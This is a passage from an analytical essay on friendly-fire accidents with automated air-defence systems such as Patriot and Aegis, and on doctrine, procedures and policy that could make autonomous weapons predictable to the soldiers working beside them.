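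The battery's radar was tracking a descending object that didn't answer IFF queries, which was enough to meet the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were broad because Patriot has to recognise such missiles anywhere in the world. According to the inquiry, they should have covered only the threats known to be in Iraq. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, known as Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used.

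The battery's crew had the software's classification and about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery, which cut them off from the wider air picture. The Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to recognise false alarms. The inquiry found that the software might have reclassified the track if they had waited.

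The Tornado's crew assumed that their IFF was working. It had passed a check on the ground, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. But there is no evidence that the aircraft answered any query on that mission. Investigators later found that some power failures in the equipment might not trigger a cockpit warning, and they inferred that one had occurred.

The outcome could have been different if the people involved had had more information. If the airmen had known that their IFF was not working, they could have followed the procedure for flying without it, although the inquiry found the instructions misleading. If the battery's crew had seen the wider air picture, they would probably have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Tornado might also have flown a different route if the people who wrote the approach procedure had taken account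 of where the batteries were.

The inquiry concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made misidentification more likely, but loading them might not have saved the aircraft. If the power failure had completely disabled the Tornado's IFF equipment, it could not have replied in either mode.

#### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look at each target before anyone fired. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

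Patriot then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile, found a Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

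The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An officer aware of the mode would surely have given a different order. Better IFF might have made no difference, because on this account the track did not come from an aircraft, so there was nothing at that position to reply. The pilot could not have corrected the track either.

Hawley had earlier described the error differently, writing in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's summary gives the same account. If that account is right, the error was in classifying a real track, and a good IFF reply might have saved the pilot. The Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

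After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its authorisation, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles during the invasion. Crews often have too little time to request authorisation before a ballistic missile hits, but no more ballistic missiles arrived, so nobody found out whether the restriction would have prevented an interception.

#### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

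An F-16 pilot also mistook the radar of an automated Patriot battery for that of an enemy missile system and fired on it. The battery's crew presumably assumed that friendly pilots would know the battery's location or recognise its radar. Either would probably have prevented the shot. The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary gives no cause beyond the pilot's mistaken belief.

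#### Why the batteries were so easily wrong

The Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" during the war. It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The Board also found that Patriot batteries, AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships were far from being able to share tracks and match them with one another. A battery could be "very much alone", connected mainly to its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes only weakly.

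The Board's other main criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, not a war with about 41,000 friendly flights and nine ballistic missile engagements.

How far a crew should trust a missile alarm depends partly on how many missiles the enemy fires. Suppose the software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 20,500 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it makes two such mistakes. If the enemy fires nine missiles, two of the software's 11 alarms (18%) are friendly aircraft. If the enemy fires 900, two of 902 alarms (0.2%) are. The software's error rates are the same in both wars, but a crew trained for the war with 900 missiles would trust the alarms far too much in the war with nine.

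Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, even if each engagement counts as an independent trial. Dividing the two accidents by 41,000 flights instead gives a rate of about one in 20,000. That rate is closer to what a pilot needs to judge the danger of flying, but a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needs something like the share of engagements.

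The Army already had information that could have made its Patriot crews more careful. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system's software misclassifying tracks, but that this never reached the crews' training or procedures. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The crews therefore knew less about the system than the testers did, and the crews and the system also had different information about what was in the sky. Their screens would not have revealed the problem, because a misclassified aircraft looks like a missile on the display.

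### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was much better connected to other units than the Patriot battery in Kuwait, at least when its equipment worked. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it was in the Red Sea, defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its strike group against drones and missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen. Within about a minute, it fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier. One destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

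The Navy released a redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes from it at length.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, builds its tracks from radar, IFF and data links, and all of these had problems. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Link 16 data link had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The IFF equipment was also failing intermittently, sometimes displaying out-of-date replies and sometimes not matching replies to tracks from the ships' shared radar network.

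Marine Corps Times reports that the main Link 16 outage that evening lasted from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The shots came at about 11:25 p.m. in the same time zone. The outage alone therefore can't explain why the jets had no friendly label more than two hours later, though it may have left the crew knowing less about who was in the air.

According to The Washington Times (2025), a shift change took place in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the IFF system was failing. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

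Some of their ignorance came from the planning. The Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence but took no part in planning the group's attack on Yemen that day. The air-defence plan did not reach every unit involved. When commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending against drones, the captain was surprised and called superiors to raise concerns. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

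The airmen in the first jet watched the cruiser fire. They assumed its missile was meant for a drone they had been looking for themselves, and realised their mistake only when the missile turned towards them. They presumably also assumed their own air-defence ship would recognise a jet coming in to land.

Two facts would have been especially useful to the people on watch: the IFF was unreliable, and friendly jets were still in the air. Some invented figures show how these work together. Suppose working IFF gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and faulty IFF from only 50%, while missiles never reply. Silence is then 20 times likelier from a missile than from a friendly aircraft if the IFF works, but only twice as likely if it is faulty. Suppose also that the crew would give an approaching object a 10% chance of being a missile if they knew that jets were still returning, and 90% if they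 thought every jet had landed. Once the object fails to reply, they should estimate the chance of a missile as follows:

| | Crew thinks IFF works | Crew knows IFF is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crew thinks every jet has landed | 99% | 95% |
| Crew knows jets are still returning | 69% | 18% |

Telling the crew about the faulty IFF makes little difference if they think there are no friendly aircraft left to reply. Telling them about the jets helps more, but they would still think the object is probably a missile. They need both facts to be reasonably confident that it is friendly.

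At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal adviser noticed that a screen correctly showed friendly tracks on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile. A voice then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

#### Whom the Navy blamed

The Navy's investigators put the most blame on the Gettysburg's captain, whom the Navy had relieved in January 2025. They called the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* adds that they faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions no equipment fault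 and attributes the accident to too little joint training, too little readiness on the cruiser to challenge mistakes, and poor cohesion in the group.

But the equipment clearly mattered. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis. This makes it hard to explain the accident mainly by one officer's judgement. The investigators themselves wrote that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

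### USS Vincennes, 1988

The best-known accident with an Aegis ship happened on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. Operators nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The inquiry thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part. The airliner's pilots were on a scheduled route and had little reason to expect a warship to take them for an attacker. The crew might not have fired if someone had read the altitude aloud from the display. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* calls the Gettysburg accident all the more puzzling because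 that ship had a far more advanced version of Aegis, better sensors and deep networking.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

In March 2026, early in the American campaign against Iran, friendly fire brought down three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) takes this number from Congressional Research Service data. Sources cited in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* describe the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire. About a month later, one of the pilots was flying another jet over Iran when a surface-to-air missile hit it.

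No inquiry has published a cause. The poorly connected national air-defence systems that the Defense Daily commentary criticised may be to blame, but nobody has published the evidence needed to show this, such as what identity the jets had on Kuwaiti screens or whether their IFF replied.

On 4 December 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, US Central Command provisionally attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the incident followed Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces. Rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition, and a full investigation is under way. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it was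 unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly. Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16, but Iranian accounts conflicted.

"Incorrect targeting" could describe a pilot's mistake, a wrong label sent over a data link, a sensor fault or several of these together. Until investigators publish what each aircraft's displays showed, we can conclude little from the case except that American aircraft can still endanger one another.

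### Other explanations for the same accidents

Differences in information explain the Tornado accident much better than those involving the Gettysburg and the Vincennes. The Tornado inquiry found no fault with the battery's crew, who had a minute to respond to a wrong classification and no way to check it against the wider picture. On the Gettysburg, however, investigators found "multiple data points" from which the operators should have recognised that the jets were friendly. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available in the same room.

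Poor training is an obvious alternative explanation. The Army's inquiry into the Patriot accidents criticised training that relied on rote drills instead of judgement, and called the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. A better-trained crew might have questioned the classification on the same screen.

A related explanation is that crews trusted Patriot too much. Its organisational culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", a phrase Hawley quotes. Crews who think this way might fire even when they have good evidence against the machine's classification, so giving them more information would not be enough. But if they trusted Patriot partly because nobody had told them about its failures in testing, missing information contributed to their trust.

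Workload could also have produced many of the same errors, because tired or overloaded people can miss a fact that is plainly on the display. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the Patriot operator's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Gettysburg's crew faced something closer to sustained pressure. Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, and that night they retaliated sooner than the crew expected.

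In *Machine Failing* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the way armed forces acquire and develop software contributes to accidents, because developers get too little feedback from users before the design becomes hard to change. Ding's cases include Patriot and the Vincennes. Hawley similarly criticises an "irreversible waterfall", in which the Pentagon fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves through development, testing and field use without going back. This would explain why known faults, such as Patriot's misclassifications, persisted.

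Ding's argument is compatible with an explanation based on missing information, because a rigid development process could be why designers didn't know how crews used the system and crews didn't know how it failed. But if the process is the root cause, it has to change too, since a better data link would fix one gap and the next software version would open another.

It is hard to tell from an accident report whether the crew's training or the information it had was decisive, because training, displays, workload and software all affect a real accident at once. In the same accident, a better-trained crew might have held its fire with the same displays, and the original crew might also have held its fire with better displays.

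After 2003, the Army added oversight to firing decisions, accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and taught crews how to check its classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that warning crews about false classifications was not enough. Poor training may still have been the cause, since Hawley also thought the courses were still too short and operators moved on before they became proficient.

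The choice of method can also bias the findings. McCarthy analysed the Tornado accident with a model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which accidents most often occur when a controller's picture of a process does not match the process itself. This helps find problems that a search for broken parts would miss, such as procedure writers not considering where the batteries were. But an analyst who looks for such mismatches will probably find some in any accident, including one that a different crew would have avoided.

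### What investigators can't see

Investigators judge the decisions that led to an accident already knowing how it ended. The Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 accident because, in its view, there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias. In the Tornado case, the missing communications equipment must have looked like one supply delay among many before the accident. It became significant only because a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working flew over that battery.

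The Navy's standard for the Gettysburg's captain raises a similar difficulty. Investigators had time to gather facts from several ships and aircraft, while the captain had to decide during an attack, with a confused crew. A fact can be "available" in a ship's computer, or in the memory of a sailor who has just gone off shift, without reaching the person who decides. The investigators may still be right that the captain should have held fire, because part of a captain's job is to make sure that such facts get reported.

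Investigations also rarely examine operations that ended without an accident. The Gettysburg's IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks without anyone shooting down a friendly aircraft. Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in many exercises before 2003, and CNA's analysts found that mismatched displays are common. Missing or conflicting information is therefore a poor predictor of an accident, even if it is one of the causes.

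Suppose every friendly-fire accident follows a serious mismatch in information, but so do 80% of uneventful missions. Discovering a mismatch then multiplies the odds of an accident by only 1.25. If accidents happen on one mission in 10,000, a commander who learns of a mismatch should raise the estimated risk to one in 8,000, an increase that hardly justifies cancelling the mission. Yet in this example, removing every mismatch would prevent every accident. Accident records alone can't show how common mismatches are on uneventful missions, because nobody writes a report when the IFF system fails but the crew holds fire.

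Studying near misses would help fill the gap. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot's automatic mode nearly caused friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was impressed with the system after that war and grew complacent. If it had counted those close calls and compared them with engagements in which crews caught the error, it might have learned which information helped crews catch such errors before Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003.

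Some of the physical evidence is also missing or secret. Investigators inferred the Tornado's power failure from the lack of replies and later work on the equipment. The Navy redacted many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. Outsiders therefore have to rely on summaries by organisations that have reputations and budgets to protect and could face legal liability.

The record also has no good baseline for human error. People misidentify targets without automation, as the attack on the Patriot radar shows. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. Larry Lewis of CNA, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance, argues in *Redefining Human Control* (2018) that human judgement in the decision to fire is no guarantee against such mistakes.

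None of this gives a rate comparable to Patriot's 18%. The Gulf War figure is a share of deaths, most of them among ground forces, while the Patriot figure is a share of engagements. Enemy fire also killed few Americans, which makes the share killed by friendly fire look large, just as the low number of Iraqi missiles made Patriot's rate look high. To compare people with machines fairly, analysts would have to give both the same mixture of friendly and hostile objects and count how many of each kind they shot at.

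Automated defence against ballistic missiles may have no purely human alternative to compare it with. Hawley, who is deeply sceptical of how the Army used the automatic mode, accepts that these engagements are too fast and complicated for people to control each step. If crews had never fired in 2003, they would have caused no friendly-fire accidents, but they would also have let nine ballistic missiles through to the areas they were defending.

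## Doctrine and procedures that could make joint behaviour predictable

Commanders can limit where, when and at what a weapon may fire, which gives them options between letting it fire freely and switching it off. A soldier who knows these limits can rule out some of the weapon's actions without seeing its sensor data, but can't predict from the limits alone what it will do next.

### Limits on place and time

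A geographic box is an area on a map outside which a weapon must not attack. If an armed drone may attack only north of a river, a patrol south of the river can be confident that the drone won't attack it, whatever the drone's camera detects and whatever its software assumes. The patrol and the drone don't need to share data for this to work, but the patrol loses this assurance if it crosses the river.

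The box works only if the drone's estimate of its own position is accurate. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation and the drone's accelerometers have the small error described earlier (0.01 metres per second squared), that estimate will be 500 metres off after a little over five minutes. So if commanders keep their troops at least 500 metres outside the box, the drone should stop attacking five minutes after it loses the signal. Spoofing is more dangerous because the drone still receives a signal, though a false one, so the five-minute limit never starts.

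A time window limits how far a weapon can travel before it has to stop. A loitering munition flying at 30 metres per second can cover 108 kilometres in an hour but only 9 in five minutes.

Time limits can also protect people when messages fail. Suppose a drone may attack only while it has permission, and each permission its operator sends expires after ten minutes. An operator who learns that friendly troops want to enter the area stops sending permissions. If the last permission expires at 14:10, the drone won't attack after that, whether or not it received that permission, because missing one only makes it stop sooner. The coordinated attack problem doesn't rule out this guarantee, because the operator only needs to know what the drone won't do. However, the troops may have to wait up to ten minutes, and an enemy can stop the drone from attacking by jamming the permissions.

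US policy already sets similar limits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator.

### Weapons control status

Air-defence commanders also set a weapons control status, which tells crews what to do about aircraft they can't identify:

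- Weapons free: crews may fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

In an example with invented numbers, a battery identifies 95 of 100 friendly aircraft correctly, labels 4 "unknown" and mistakes 1 for hostile. Of 20 hostile aircraft, it identifies 15 correctly, labels 4 "unknown" and mistakes 1 for friendly.

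| Status | Friendly aircraft it may fire at | Hostile aircraft it may fire at |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 of 100 | 19 of 20 |
| Tight | 1 of 100 | 15 of 20 |
| Hold | None, except in self-defence or on order | None, except in self-defence or on order |

Changing the weapons control status from free to tight protects four friendly aircraft but also spares four hostile ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the hostile aircraft would do if they got through.

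The weapons control status helps when information is missing, but not when it is wrong. Under weapons tight, a friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile is still in danger. Even weapons hold would have allowed the shot at the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew believed a missile was attacking them.

An autonomous weapon also needs a numerical definition of "positively identified". The armed vehicle in the truck example fired when it calculated at least an 80% chance that the truck was hostile. If another country's vehicle requires 99%, the two will behave differently under the same order. Soldiers who know only that the status is "tight" may not realise this, so somebody has to tell them each vehicle's threshold.

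### A written list of assumptions

A briefing could include a short list of what the machine takes as given, how old its information is, and who must report a change. For the armed vehicle guarding the road, part of the list might look like this:

| The machine takes as given | Source and age | Who reports a change |
|---|---|---|
| No friendly convoy is due | Traffic schedule, 12 hours old | Convoy headquarters |
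| Its satellite position is correct | Built into the software | Electronic-warfare unit |
| The heat pattern is 8 times likelier from a hostile truck | Trials in cool weather, last year | Software maintainers |
| Every truck is hostile or friendly, never civilian | Built into the software | Nobody, so the crew must allow for it |

With the list, a soldier can see that the schedule is out of date and load the new one, which in the truck example would have stopped the machine from firing. If the soldier can't correct an assumption, such as the missing civilian category, he or she at least knows when to expect trouble.

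The evidence that such lists would work is only indirect. In the laboratory, short briefings helped people predict a robot that could see through a curtain, but prompts about the facts a model lacked didn't necessarily improve people's own predictions. A useful list should therefore also describe how the machine will behave if an assumption is wrong. For example, "may fire at civilian trucks" is more useful to a soldier than "two-category classifier".

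Keeping the list current is the main difficulty. If each assumption has a 1% chance of becoming outdated on any given day, a list of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of containing a new error by the next day, while a list of five has about a 5% chance. A short list of the assumptions most likely to get someone killed is therefore better than a complete list that nobody maintains.

The Defense Science Board also noted that the conditions in which a machine is competent depend on the situation and can change during a mission, so a list written beforehand may not be enough. The Board suggested running a simulation alongside the machine to show when the machine might be leaving those conditions. The simulation could catch changes that the list would miss, but only if its assumptions are right.

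### What a machine does when its signals fail

A machine that has lost its radio link can't report what it is doing, so its teammates need to know beforehand what it will do. Usually it will return home, wait where it is, land, or continue its task. If everyone nearby knows which to expect, that knowledge makes up for some of the data the two sides can no longer exchange.

A drone that loses its link and flies straight home may surprise its own air-defence crews. If the same fault disabled its IFF, they will see an unannounced approaching object that doesn't answer their queries, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. They therefore need to know its return route, height and timing before it takes off. A ground vehicle that stops is safer for the people in front of it but may block the convoy behind.

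An operator may also conclude that the link has failed when the machine has detected no fault. This can happen when a drone still receives its operator's messages but its own replies no longer get through. The operator expects the drone to fly home, but it continues its mission. Designers can reduce this danger by having the drone treat the link as lost whenever the operator stops acknowledging its reports. The mismatch may then last a minute or so, while the drone waits for an acknowledgement, instead of the rest of the mission.

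Software faults can also stop a system from following a fixed rule. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It was supposed to return to base, but because of a software problem it flew into restricted airspace near Washington instead. One incident is little evidence of how often such rules fail, but it shows why air-defence crews can't treat a planned return route as certain.

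An enemy can trigger these responses deliberately. The Defense Science Board listed fail-safe and return-to-base modes among the features an adversary might exploit. If every drone returns to base when it loses its link, an enemy can clear the area of drones by jamming them. It may be better to have separate rules for dangerous tasks. A drone without a link could stop attacking but continue to photograph the area, so the force would lose some firepower but keep its reconnaissance.

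### Reporting a faulty sensor

People who rely on another unit's sensor need to know when it stops working properly. On the USS Gettysburg, the new watch didn't know that the ship's IFF was failing. A duty to report a degraded sensor to everyone who depends on it, including the next watch and nearby aircraft, as well as to the repair team, would address this problem.

A fault report should include what the fault means for the recipient's decisions. "IFF processor fault" may mean little to a pilot, but a pilot warned that "this ship may not recognise you as friendly" knows to stay away or call by radio. For the ship's own crew, the report should explain that a missing IFF reply is no longer strong evidence of an enemy.

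Some faults produce no warning, as investigators suspected of the Tornado's IFF. Crews can look for such faults by counting the known friendly aircraft that fail to reply. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that working IFF gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and faulty IFF from 50%. A missed reply is then ten times as likely if the equipment is faulty. If the crew starts with a 5% suspicion of a fault, one missed reply raises it to 34%, and a second, from a different aircraft, raises it to 84%. Requiring a warning after two missed replies would therefore catch many hidden faults before the crew has to identify an unknown aircraft.

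The Defense Science Board wanted autonomous machines to monitor their own condition and warn teammates when they have left, or are likely to leave, the conditions they were designed for. But a force with hundreds of machines could produce more warnings than anyone can read. Warnings about identity and position should probably interrupt people, while a report of a slightly weak battery can wait. Fault reports would also be useful to an enemy who intercepted them, so they need an encrypted link, but that link may be what has failed.

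### Rehearsal and a machine's service record

When a soldier joins a new unit, rank and service history give the others a rough idea of what to expect. The Defense Science Board proposed giving human teammates a similar record of an autonomous system's training, experience and abilities. Alternatively, people and machine could rehearse missions together and form expectations from what they see.

A machine's record is harder to interpret than a soldier's. People can reasonably assume that a driver with ten years' experience on mountain roads will cope with a slightly different mountain, but a learned system may fail after a change that a person would hardly notice. The record should show how well the machine performed in each set of conditions, because a list of the images used in training may only create false confidence.

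Machines have one advantage over soldiers, which is that identical copies of a program can share a record, so every unit that uses the same version can learn of a near miss in any one of them. If the machines keep learning in the field, their behaviour will gradually diverge and each will need its own record. That record should include what the machine learned in action, since, as the Board warned, an enemy could stage misleading situations to train it badly.

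Every update should also come with a list of cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs US agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Even when the government has approved a change, soldiers who learned to work with the old version still need to be told about the new one.

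The experiments support rehearsal more than records. People predicted a robot much better after watching it once, and drone crews gained more from practising with a pilot that shared information early than from learning about its shortcomings. The participants were students doing short tasks, but the difference makes sense because rehearsal lets people practise acting on what they know.

Ordinary rehearsals are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a machine does something dangerous on one mission in 200, ten rehearsals have only about a 5% chance of showing it. Planners have to create the rare situations on purpose, for example by cutting the link or giving the machine an outdated map. They should also practise handing over control, because people who are busy with another task are bad at suddenly taking over and diagnosing a problem. This training takes time that busy forces may not have.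 The Gettysburg, for example, had spent little time with its strike group before the accident.

### Patriot and Aegis under different rules

The US Army and Navy have long used different operating rules for weapon systems that offer their crews similar choices. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that crews of both the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can identify targets and fire manually, or let the system do either or both.

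Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because crews have so little time to stop a ballistic missile. The Navy gave several sailors the job of identifying each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically. Aegis crews can also limit automation by place and task, because they can turn on automatic functions separately. One function sends friend-or-foe (IFF) queries only within a chosen area, another assigns identities, and a third removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter.

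Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's policies biased crews towards trusting the system, while the Navy's favoured human decisions. The evidence about Patriot's culture supports the conclusion about the Army. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 accidents, a person had to approve the shot and did so based on a wrong identification. The rule requiring human approval had little effect because training had taught crews to accept the system's output.

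The Aegis accidents make it hard to conclude that the Navy's approach is safer. The Vincennes accident killed far more people than the Patriot accidents did. Kahn and colleagues treat it as the opposite failure, in which people relied too little on a machine that was right.

About a month after the comparison appeared, the Gettysburg shot down an American jet. Navy investigators said people had relied too much on the ship's technology. So a policy that favours human decisions doesn't necessarily prevent excessive trust in technology, at least when the crew is under pressure and its equipment is failing.

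The Navy's written instructions may also have encouraged mistakes. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, sailors were warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they were told, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This reasoning is wrong, because the more likely the equipment is to be faulty, the weaker a missing reply is as evidence of an enemy. It isn't clear whether the Gettysburg's crew had similar instructions in 2024, but a default like that could defeat the purpose of the Navy's emphasis on human judgement.

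The comparison also mixes the effect of the rules with other differences. Patriot crews in 2003 were defending mainly against ballistic missiles and had poor communications. Ships have larger crews and different sensors. Accident counts are too small to separate these causes. Suppose the true share of engagements against friendly aircraft was 18% for one service and 9% for the other. Analysts would need about 225 engagements from each service to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, but American Patriot units had 11 in 2003.

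Rules can change what happens in a particular case. The launch that killed the F/A-18 pilot, for example, depended on commanders having decided to combine automatic mode with launchers on standby. A different combination would have produced a different result. The comparison supports matching the default to the threat and making sure everyone knows the default, but it doesn't show which service's general approach causes fewer accidents.

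### What current rules require

The Department of Defense directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments". Their controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and give clear feedback on the system's status. Before a weapon enters service, officials must check that someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could cause failures. That comes close to a duty to keep the list of assumptions current. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026) still listed operators' and commanders' understanding among the policy's requirements.

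Three gaps matter for mixed teams:

- The directive covers weapons, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed supply vehicle or reconnaissance drone, even though soldiers may die because they misread one.
- Its requirements for training and understanding are about operators and commanders. They don't mention the infantry walking beside the machine or the pilots flying over it.
- Senior officials don't have to review supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. That exemption appears to cover the main uses of Patriot and Aegis, the systems behind most of the accidents described above, though they still need testing.

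The requirements described here come from the 2023 version of the directive, which may already have changed. In June 2026, a White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines those four terms but not predictability. A machine could meet all four definitions and still act in ways that a soldier without its data wouldn't expect.

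A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire. He listed geographic limits and the ability to stop an attack among the existing protections, and asked how the new version would prevent such accidents. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law. If Congress passed it, a defence secretary could no longer remove those requirements by reissuing a directive.

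CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The weapons rules would then cover some of the information problem, because misidentification often happens before the data reach the weapon. Responsibility for the procedures may also change, as *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is working to set up a new command for autonomous warfare. This command could give the services common rules for lost links and fault reports, which would help most where their machines operate together.

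The UK's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), builds on principles that require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. NATO's 2021 principles similarly call for AI that people can understand, and can disengage or switch off if it behaves in unintended ways. Commanders still have to turn these principles into procedures, for example by deciding who tells an allied battery that a drone's friend-or-foe identification (IFF) has failed.

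China addressed predictability in a 2022 paper for the UN talks. It listed several features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that people cannot stop it once it has started and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Because China presented these as features of a single category, a weapon that people can stop might fall outside it, even if its behaviour badly surprised its own side.

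#### The November 2026 conference

International talks have produced some agreement on control measures but no binding rules. In 2023, government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a report that included operator training and limits on a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Travers (2026) reported in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that states would discuss a possible basis for a future instrument at the convention's review conference in Geneva, beginning on 16 November 2026.

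The UN arms conference didn't start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the failure to opposition from Russia and the United States.

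Soldiers working beside these machines will continue to get most of their protection from national rules and agreements between allies. A treaty could make states adopt limits they would otherwise reject, but an army can restrict where a machine operates or tell neighbouring units about a broken sensor without one.

### Speed, secrecy and allies

Commanders may object that tight limits waste the speed they bought the machine for. Against a ballistic missile, asking permission can take longer than the missile's remaining flight. Rules could differ by target, so that a battery can fire automatically at ballistic missiles but needs approval for anything that might be an aircraft. This keeps much of the speed advantage, but it depends on telling the two apart. According to some accounts, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, in which case it would have fired automatically under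 these rules.

Limits can also change with the situation. A box far from friendly units can be large and last for hours, while one beside a patrol should be small and last for minutes. The objection is strongest during a massed attack near friendly forces, when both waiting and firing are likely to kill people on the commander's own side. No procedure removes that choice, but agreeing on it beforehand lets friendly pilots stay away.

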